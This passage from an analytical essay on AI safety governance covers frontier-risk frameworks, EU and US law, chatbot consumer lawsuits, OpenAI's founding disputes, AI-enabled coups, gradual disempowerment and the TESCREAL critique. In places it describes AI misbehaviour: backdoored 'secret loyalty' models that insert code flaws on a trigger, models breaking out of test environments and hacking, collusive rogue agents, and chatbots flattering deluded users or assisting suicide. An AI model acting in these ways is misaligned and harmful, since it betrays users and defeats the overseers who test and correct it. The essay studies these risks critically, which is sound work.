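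| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would | Does all AI research itself, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at the high threshold needed safeguards before release. One at the critical threshold needed them even during development.

The last row of the table turns the fast takeoff hypothesis into something a company can check. Good and Yudkowsky argued about what a self-improving machine would do, and OpenAI chose a speed of improvement at which the company would have to respond. The framework had no threshold for unfair treatment, because harms such as a thousand wrongly refused loans are not new and do not kill thousands of people. The same revision removed the category for persuasion, which OpenAI decided to handle through its rules for users and other measures.

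The European Union publicly narrowed its focus in a similar way. Its AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet those duties. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. The code requires companies to assess four risks in every such model: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

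The first draft, in November 2024, had also included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, over the objections of some members of the European Parliament. The final version of that list also includes concentration of power. A company must therefore consider whether its model threatens equality or democracy, but has more freedom to decide that it does not. The European rules still cover more than OpenAI's framework, and the AI Act has separate rules for software that screens job applicants or rates borrowers.

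### From Safety to Security

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the interior ministry on crime, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The institute therefore took on some present-day harms because they were crimes, but not discrimination by lawful businesses.

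The new name could mislead people who know the term from computer science. Lin and colleagues use "AI security" to mean protecting an AI system from attackers, whereas the British government mainly meant protecting the country from what people might do with AI. By Lin and colleagues' definitions, a medical program can be secure against data theft and still be unsafe because of its biases. Under its new priorities, the institute largely left such a program to other regulators.

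After the change of name, the institute continued to study how a model might escape control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Officials could present loss of control as a security problem, but they had no similar way to present unfair credit scores.

The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government's interventions in 2026 have followed the same priorities as Britain's. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the government's request, before releasing it publicly on 9 July.

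*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but did not publish it. By October, the White House had a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An intelligence chief now oversees policy on the superintelligence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about. Intelligence agencies know a lot about foreign attackers, and keeping tests secret can stop those attackers from learning from them. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking which dangers the tests cover, including whether they cover any that come from the government.

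### Consumer law and child safety

People harmed by current products relied on older laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

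A state attorney general can bring such a case without a law about AI, because consumer-protection laws already forbid companies to mislead customers. The state can compare what a company said about its product with what the product did, and a court can then order penalties or changes. The state doesn't have to show that the model could kill thousands of people or that its abilities are new. But it can usually act only after people have bought the product, and often after someone has been harmed.

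California enacted separate laws for distant and immediate dangers within about two weeks in 2025. On 29 September its governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over a billion dollars of damage, and involves a weapon of mass destruction, a crime that a model commits autonomously, or a model that evades control. On 13 October he signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, the programs people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

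The separation makes legal sense because a bereaved family and a weapons inspector need different remedies, but the causes of the harms are less distinct. If training rewards a chatbot for answers that users like, it may learn to agree with a deluded person, just as Hibbard's happiness machine might have produced models of smiling faces instead of happy people. One team of engineers could work on both the mild and extreme forms of that fault, even though consumer lawyers handle the mild form and frontier regulators handle the extreme one.

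### The argument of "Whose Safety?"

Racial discrimination has drawn less attention from lawmakers than child safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that its absence from company frameworks shows whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. They set no threshold that obliges a company to act if its model works much worse for Black users or spreads stereotypes on a large scale. Silva names two exceptions. The chip company NVIDIA has an independent ethics committee review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, counts discrimination among the harms of ordinary use.

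Silva then looked for the same pattern in research, using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it exceeded the number of ethics papers for the first time. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm using safety vocabulary.

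Part of this result follows from the definitions, as Silva acknowledges. The instructions required the models to classify a paper on social bias as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. The figure of three out of 254 is stronger evidence, because the models recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its field. But conference abstracts are a poor guide to what safety researchers fear. By the same count, only 28 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous abilities, deception or the control of untrustworthy models, but the field is clearly not indifferent to these topics. The corpus also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the work on them appears.

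Silva's best example is harm caused by safety measures themselves. Several studies found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models polite, disadvantage people who write in African American English. A filter may mark their ordinary sentences as abuse. The researchers published these findings as ethics research, although the problem was in the safety measures.

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that other laws already cover discrimination. US law forbids employers, landlords and lenders to discriminate by race, whether a person or a program makes the decision. A company's framework is meant for harms that no court could remedy afterwards, whereas a court can compensate someone who wrongly lost a job.

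The reply holds fairly well for a bank that uses a biased model to choose borrowers. It holds less well when the victim cannot find out that a program made the decision, or when the developer is at fault rather than the bank. Enforcement also depends on who governs. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking rule does unjustified harm to one group. Biased software often works this way. States and individuals can still sue under many discrimination laws. The reply largely fails for Silva's language filters, because US discrimination law mostly concerns jobs, housing, credit and public services, and a filter can delete a person's messages without denying them any of these.

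A company could close some of this gap without treating bias as a danger to humanity. It could compare a model's error rates across groups before release and delay the release if the difference exceeded a limit. These tests exist and cost far less than a trial with biological laboratories.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules for frontier AI, but as of early December 2026 none of the main proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

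| Proposal | Main sponsors | Distinctive powers | Dangers it addresses most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, liability, limits on the pace of progress | Loss of control, runaway self-improvement, threats to public safety and infrastructure |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | A licence before any advanced model's release, with independent testing | Dangerous abilities and loss of control |
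| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent testing, but no binding federal safety standards | Dangers that evaluators find in a particular model |

The sponsors' reasons show how much the events of 2026 changed the argument. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" and hack other firms. She names public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, but not discrimination or children. Senator Adam Schiff had written in September of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and said he had been hearing about an existential threat for years. Misalignment has regained some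 of the attention it lost to misuse after Bletchley, because lawmakers now have incidents to point to.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. This matters for present-day harms because states have done much of the work on chatbots and children. An earlier draft from Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Other Democrats want a wider federal law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

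Some companies want legislation too. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent lawmakers a draft requiring frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Leading companies already say they do similar things, so the law would mainly bind competitors that do less. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Such a ban could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2002 definition.

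The SAFE AI Act has the clearest link to the early community's ideas. It would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, and keep a required level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research, the process that Good described in 1965 and that Yudkowsky once wanted to start as soon as possible. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months, so the limits on growth would come too late if a fast takeoff began before then.

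## Why did concentration of power become a central worry?

By 2026 many people in AI safety were worried about what a president, a general or the head of an AI company might do with an AI system that worked perfectly. They also worried about what AI systems themselves might do, which is the main subject of the bills before Congress. Hibbard had forecast in 2003 that the rich and powerful would give AI their own goals, but his forecast led to no research programme. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found eight kinds of risk in safety papers published up to November 2023, and concentration of power was not among them. Meanwhile, the founders of OpenAI had been arguing about it in private.

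### OpenAI's founding emails

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with this email. Google owned DeepMind, and in 2016 Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Bostrom had called such an arrangement a singleton and thought it might turn out well, but Musk thought it would be terrible if DeepMind won.

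The founders' first remedy was to make OpenAI a nonprofit. Altman proposed requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. By the summer of 2017, the founders had decided they needed far more money than donors would give. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever believed hardware costing less than $10 billion would eventually be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a better-than-human form of AI. The founders agreed to start a company, then fell out over who would control it.

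Musk proposed appointing four directors himself, with Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman holding three other seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to about sixteen, when his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But he also proposed that new directors would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two directors could keep a newcomer out, so Musk's four could have preserved their majority indefinitely. He doubted that it would matter, because in his experience boards of sensible people rarely came down to a single vote.

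On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", said they shared that fear, and argued against a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They admitted they had been careless about the question because planning for success had seemed arrogant. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive and how AGI was connected to his political goals. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he'd had enough. He left the board in February 2018.

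OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while Musk was suing it, and chose which messages to include. Even so, the emails are good evidence that the fear was sincere, because Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their main donor over it. Each founder also readily saw the danger of someone else controlling AGI. The remedies they discussed were dividing board seats differently and reaching AGI before Google. Nobody suggested studying how a company might use AI to take power. In January 2018 Brockman urged more work on safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The early safety community treated the question of who would own AI as secondary for the same reason.

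The lawsuit has settled very little of this. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission for profit. Altman's testimony gives only his side of the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that he and his co-founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Altman also recalled that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said it might pass to his children. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he says Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect.

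In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

### Coups that need fewer people

The research programme that the founders had not thought of took shape in April 2025, when Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*. They started from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone, because plotters need soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

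Plotters also need their helpers to keep quiet. Suppose a plot takes 100 people, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving it away. The chance that it stays secret is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If machines do most of the work and the plot takes only five people, the chance is about 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a leader who can replace people with machines gains secrecy as well as cheap labour.

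Davidson and his colleagues described three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. A country that replaces its police officers with machines illustrates all three.

| Route to a coup | What might happen in the automated police force | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | The president has the machines set up to obey him, then orders them to arrest the judges who ruled against him | Rules that government AI must follow the law, with control divided among several bodies |
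| Secret loyalty | The head of the company that makes the machines hides an instruction in them, and they pass every test until he gives a signal | Independent audits for hidden loyalties, and buying from several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | A few people have the only access to a new model, and use it to plan, hack and persuade until they can take over the force | Giving several institutions access to the strongest models, and telling outsiders what those models can do |

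Researchers have built simple versions of secret loyalties. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A year later another Anthropic group gave a model a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, without seeing its training data or inner workings, so an auditor probably needs much more access than a customer has. The problem also gets harder if AI systems design their successors, because a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on without any person's help.

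The argument depends on how well machines do what their owners want. If a president attempts a coup by handing every police station to a system he does not understand, the system may end up in power instead of him. This risk gives a careful plotter a reason to hesitate, but not a reckless one. Misalignment and concentration of power can also make each other worse, since anyone in a hurry to take control is likely to skip tests.

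The safeguards are also hard to get adopted, because they restrain the same people who would have to adopt them. A president who already commands a loyal machine police force has no reason to divide control of it. Such rules are more likely to be adopted while parties and companies still don't know which of them will be in charge when the technology arrives.

### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared three months before the coup study, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They argued that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content.

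Kulveit and his colleagues thought the second reason was easy to overlook because it has always been present. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. People can buy what they want mainly because they earn wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere, and production eventually follows. Firms that insist on keeping people in charge lose business to firms that don't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes them even easier to replace.

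For governments, the closest existing parallel is a state funded by oil. Its rulers depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they need to listen less to everyone else. Kulveit and his colleagues feared that the same would happen in a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Voters could try to prevent this by law, but the companies would be using their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion.

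Suppose a country's ministers replace its police with machines because they are cheap and reduce crime, and later governments keep them for the same reasons. No president orders the arrest of judges. When people march against an unpopular law, the machines have already predicted the route and closed the roads, and no human officers are present who might sympathize. A general strike costs the treasury little because hardly any of its revenue comes from wages. The country still holds elections, but a government now risks less by ignoring them.

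Kulveit and his colleagues distinguished relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure food, land or energy. Making each machine do what its designers intend would not prevent either, since every machine in the example already does. They proposed some ways to slow the process, but wrote that nobody had a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

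Pensioners are a reasonable counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies fear them because they vote. This suggests that formal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and under governments that still need those workers. Nobody knows whether the same rights would survive if almost no voters were economically useful.

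### When small harms add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different kind of slow disaster. Toby Ord had written that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who later compared the safety and ethics literatures, called this the decisive view and proposed an accumulative alternative, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

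Her argument borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A fault in one place spreads along the connections, and some of its effects feed back and amplify it. Beyond a threshold, a small further shock changes the whole system, as when the failure of one power station brings down a grid. In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

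The police force would fail differently here. Its machines learn from biased records and keep stopping the wrong people, so residents of some districts no longer report crimes. Hackers take over a few patrols. Fake videos of police killings circulate beside real ones, and soon nobody believes either. Then a cyberattack cuts off the electricity for a week, people ignore official instructions they have no reason to trust, and order breaks down. This would be a disaster for one country, but it would become existential only if it spread through trade, alliances and armies to the rest of the world and nobody could rebuild.

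Kasirzadeh's view undermines the older practice of ranking dangers by size. Bostrom's 2002 grid put biased software and fraud far below the threshold for existential risk, but in her account they can be early stages of an existential catastrophe. If she is right, some work on present-day harms is also work on preventing catastrophe. The last step in her argument is the weakest, because societies have recovered from the Black Death and two world wars. She left it to other research to determine where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that the world was approaching one.

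*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both gradual accounts and points out that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is more plausible in Kulveit's prosperous economy than in Kasirzadeh's 2040, where mass unemployment and failing power grids might make it hard to keep building chip factories. Even so, the idea of gradual loss of control has caught on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives it a separate category and concludes that much of the remedy would have to come after AI leaves the laboratory, in how society uses it and provides for people who lose their jobs.

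### What the companies now say

OpenAI's 2018 charter, published a few weeks after Musk left the board, dealt with the subject in a single phrase, a promise to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it a whole section of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where seizing power is one of five groups of risk, alongside systems that act on their own and attacks by terrorists. He worried about swarms of autonomous weapons, total surveillance, personalized propaganda and an AI strategist that could advise a government better than any person. He feared the Chinese Communist Party most, but he also named democracies that might turn these tools on their own citizens and, with some embarrassment, AI companies.

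Amodei's warning about China serves the interests of his company, which has long wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips there. His warning about AI companies is better evidence of a change of mind in the industry, because it does not obviously benefit his own company.

In the same month, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a document describing the character and conduct that the company tries to train into the model. Anthropic wrote that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and asked Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

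This is close to the first safeguard in the coup study, and it would matter a great deal if every police machine were trained that way. But the constitution covers only the models that Anthropic offers for general use, and plotters with exclusive access would presumably prefer one of its specialized models. The company also asks Claude not to resist correction or shutdown. A machine that refused to arrest the judges would therefore have to let its owner replace it with one that agreed, so its refusal would give people time to respond but would not stop the coup by itself. A plotter could also lie to the machine, which may be unable to tell an illegal arrest from a lawful one when it sees only a single task.

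### Why then?

All the premises of the coup argument were available in 2003, and OpenAI's founders had most of them in mind by 2017. Several events after 2017 made the subject harder to put off.

AI improved over years instead of jumping to superintelligence in a week. In the old fast takeoff scenario, a government would have had hardly any time to automate its police before a machine took over. With gradual progress, there could be years when AI can replace officials and soldiers but is still under someone's control.

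The systems also turned out to follow instructions most of the time. If builders have better than a two-in-three chance of getting a system to do what they intend, the simple calculation that once favoured working on that problem starts to favour working on who controls the system. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reminder that systems don't always follow instructions, so there is still reason to study both problems.

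The cost of developing advanced AI left few organizations able to compete. By December 2018 Musk was telling the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Hazra and colleagues complain that governments strengthen the leading firms further with subsidies and national-security contracts.

Finally, states made their interest in AI obvious. Brockman's July 2017 plan already ended with a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date. In early 2026 the US defence department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute that Hibbard and Yudkowsky had conducted in the abstract by email now involved a real military, company and contract.

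This evidence doesn't prove what caused the change. The new research came from a few small groups, which might have turned to power simply because other people were already working on misalignment and misuse. The worry is also more central among researchers and some executives than in regulation, where company thresholds and government tests still deal mainly with weapons, hacking and loss of control.

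### Can safety measures concentrate power?

Some critics think the safety community's own remedies are the most likely route to the concentration of power it fears. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard argued that if the law allows only licensed organizations to build or hold the strongest models, those organizations will have a huge advantage over everyone else, and people who want power will compete to control them. He preferred to let many people use and study the models, so that defenders outnumber attackers. Yann LeCun warned the same year that campaigns about extinction would leave a handful of companies in control of AI.

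Recent events give this objection some force. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations, it kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it also decided alone who would have it. A regulator that can block a dangerous model could also block a model because its developer has angered the president. Secret testing by intelligence agencies may have other merits, but it gives the government knowledge of abilities that courts and legislators may not know exist.

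Defenders of safety rules can answer that AI was becoming concentrated without those rules. OpenAI's need for billions of dollars was unrelated to licences, and a small university still couldn't train a leading model if every safety rule were abolished. Publishing a model for free does spread power, but somebody with a million chips can run far more copies than somebody with one. If the model can help make a biological weapon, publishing it also gives that ability to people whom no court or election restrains.

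Safety measures differ in how they affect the concentration of power. Requiring companies to publish test results, protecting employees who report wrongdoing and letting outsiders audit models all reduce the power of the people at the top. Merging the leading laboratories into one government project would increase it, and Hadshar and Davidson argued against such a merger in 2024 partly for that reason. Restricted access falls in between. Davidson and his colleagues wanted to keep dangerously capable models from the general public but share them among enough separate institutions that none could use them unopposed. For a model that can break into computers, that might mean giving access to rival companies, the legislature's experts and the courts' technical advisers as well as the army. Each extra recipient makes a coup harder but a leak more likely, and nobody has worked out how many there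 should be.

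## How much do the techno-optimist origins explain?

Timnit Gebru, who left Google in the dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", objects to the origins of AI safety, whereas Howard and LeCun objected to what safety measures might lead to. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" that seven linked movements drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence. They traced these movements to eugenics, the effort to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They also argued that talk of safety helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm they already do.

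### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres made the acronym from the movements' initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about the Singularity. Cosmists, such as Ben Goertzel, expect people to merge with machines and spread through space. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong. Torres was a longtermist until about 2019 and now considers the whole bundle dangerous.

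*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes the evidence that the seven movements share ancestors, members, donors and a belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom. The donors include Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz. Gebru and Torres put the total from such billionaires at tens of billions of dollars. The movements are linked to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia's outline of the paper.

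The most damaging evidence is a 1996 message in the extropians' archive. In it Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, told the list that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he liked putting it so bluntly. He used a racial slur to illustrate how outsiders would hear the remark. Torres found the message in 2022 and described it in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Bostrom, who had heard that someone was searching the archive, had already published an apology. He called the slur repulsive but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Sandberg defended him, saying the message did not represent the man he had known for 25 years.

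Torres connects this message with Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, which included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres also cites a former effective altruist's report that the movement's leaders tested a system for scoring its members. According to the report, members lost points for an IQ below 120 or for working on poverty or climate change, and gained points for working on the safety of advanced AI.

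The scoring system is the most relevant evidence because it shows leaders considering a direct reward for one set of priorities. Bostrom's message is strong evidence of what he thought in 1996, and his remark that many people on the list would appreciate such bluntness is evidence of how he saw its members. A community where people wrote like this would probably have put off black researchers and others who cared about discrimination, leaving fewer members likely to study biased software. That is a guess, but a researcher could test it by interviewing people who looked at the community in its early years and stayed away.

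None of this shows that eugenics motivates work on general AI. Huxley's presidency is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky wanted from AI. The more plausible connection is a high regard for intelligence, which could lead people to expect that a sufficiently intelligent mind could do almost anything. But people can hold that expectation, mistaken or not, without any view about race or heredity.

Torres's definition also makes the thesis hard to test. A "TESCREAList" is anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. Suppose that each movement has some link to 30 per cent of technology executives, and that the links are independent. The share of executives with at least two links is then:

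1 − 0.7⁷ − 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.67

If links to each movement were independent, two-thirds of the AI leaders would fit the definition by chance. The links are not independent, since the same people did move from one movement to the next, which is part of Torres's argument. But a list of AI leaders who fit the definition means little without a comparison group, such as the founders of successful software companies that never tried to build general AI.

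The ambition to build general AI is older than the extropians. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Most AI researchers later settled for narrower tasks, and Goertzel helped revive the old aim by popularizing the term "artificial general intelligence". Thiel's investment in DeepMind, which came out of a Singularity Summit, is good evidence that the movement helped start the race. The movement's influence explains less about why the race continued. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which a hedge-fund manager founded in 2023, also made general AI its goal, though it may have borrowed that goal from OpenAI.

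One of Gebru and Torres's arguments does not depend on intellectual origins. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what load it must carry, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can design tests that cover all its uses. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead. Companies do test general models for particular dangers, but only those that somebody has thought of.

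### Replies to the thesis

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, replied in the Asterisk magazine article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will shape the future and that humanity's descendants should settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in voting and free speech. A medieval peasant would notice these shared beliefs and might reasonably want a word for them.

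Brennan objects that Torres infers a shared creed from these shared assumptions. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Conversely, the transhumanist David Wood says in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* that longtermism does not guide his decisions. He wants technology to improve the lives of people living today, and wants to prevent catastrophes because they would kill those people.

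Brennan also argues that the real dispute is about facts. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, and the chance of extinction from climate change at about one in a thousand. If each catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the expected deaths are 800 million and 8 million. Counting future people multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the expected toll from AI remains a hundred times larger, and anyone who rejects that ranking has to dispute the probabilities.

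This argument works for comparing two causes of extinction, but not for comparing extinction with unfair lending, because only extinction prevents future people from existing. Brennan goes too far in writing that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it", because it matters most for the harms that concern Gebru.

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as a physicist, attacked the outlook of many technology leaders more broadly in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, calling it an "ideology of technological salvation". He thought superintelligence and cities on Mars were fantasies, and argued that humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions. He also wanted stricter regulation and much higher taxes on billionaires.

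Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, wrote a hostile review, *The penalty of Adams*, for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself, arguing that nobody needs protection from a machine that cannot exist. But trying to build an impossible machine can still do damage. Companies that fail to build a superintelligence may use up electricity, invade people's privacy and sell unreliable products.

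Ćirković's better objection is that Becker separates technology from society too sharply. Ćirković cites the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who described technology as the way people deal with the material world. A vaccine, for instance, needs both a laboratory and a health service. Becker's confidence that superintelligence is a fantasy has also become harder to defend as AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

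### Warnings before the extropians

The fear of AI is older than transhumanism, so transhumanist hopes were not needed to produce it. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that people were creating their own successors, and that machines would one day treat people as people treat horses and dogs. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. The letter was partly a joke about evolution. Butler later expanded it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have banned most machinery.

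Alan Turing took the idea more seriously. In a 1951 lecture, he said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control as in *Erewhon*. In a radio talk that year, he imagined keeping machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, though he thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closest to the modern idea of misalignment. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that if people start a machine they cannot stop in time, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. His example was a computer that learns strategy from war games. If the scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had cited, replied that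 a machine has no will and only carries out its programmer's intentions. This did not address Wiener's warning, because his machine also did what its programmers had told it to do.

I. J. Good was an optimist when he wrote his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion. He opened it by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1998 he wrote in autobiographical notes that "survival" should perhaps be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing machines from taking over. Good was not an extropian, but he changed his mind in much the same way as Yudkowsky, a few years earlier.

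Wiener and other writers had the main idea independently of the extropians, but none of them started a field. Wiener treated the danger as one of several consequences of automation. The extropians expected superintelligence within their lifetimes, which gave them a practical reason to devote their careers to it. Their optimism about how soon it would arrive helps explain why organized research began with them.

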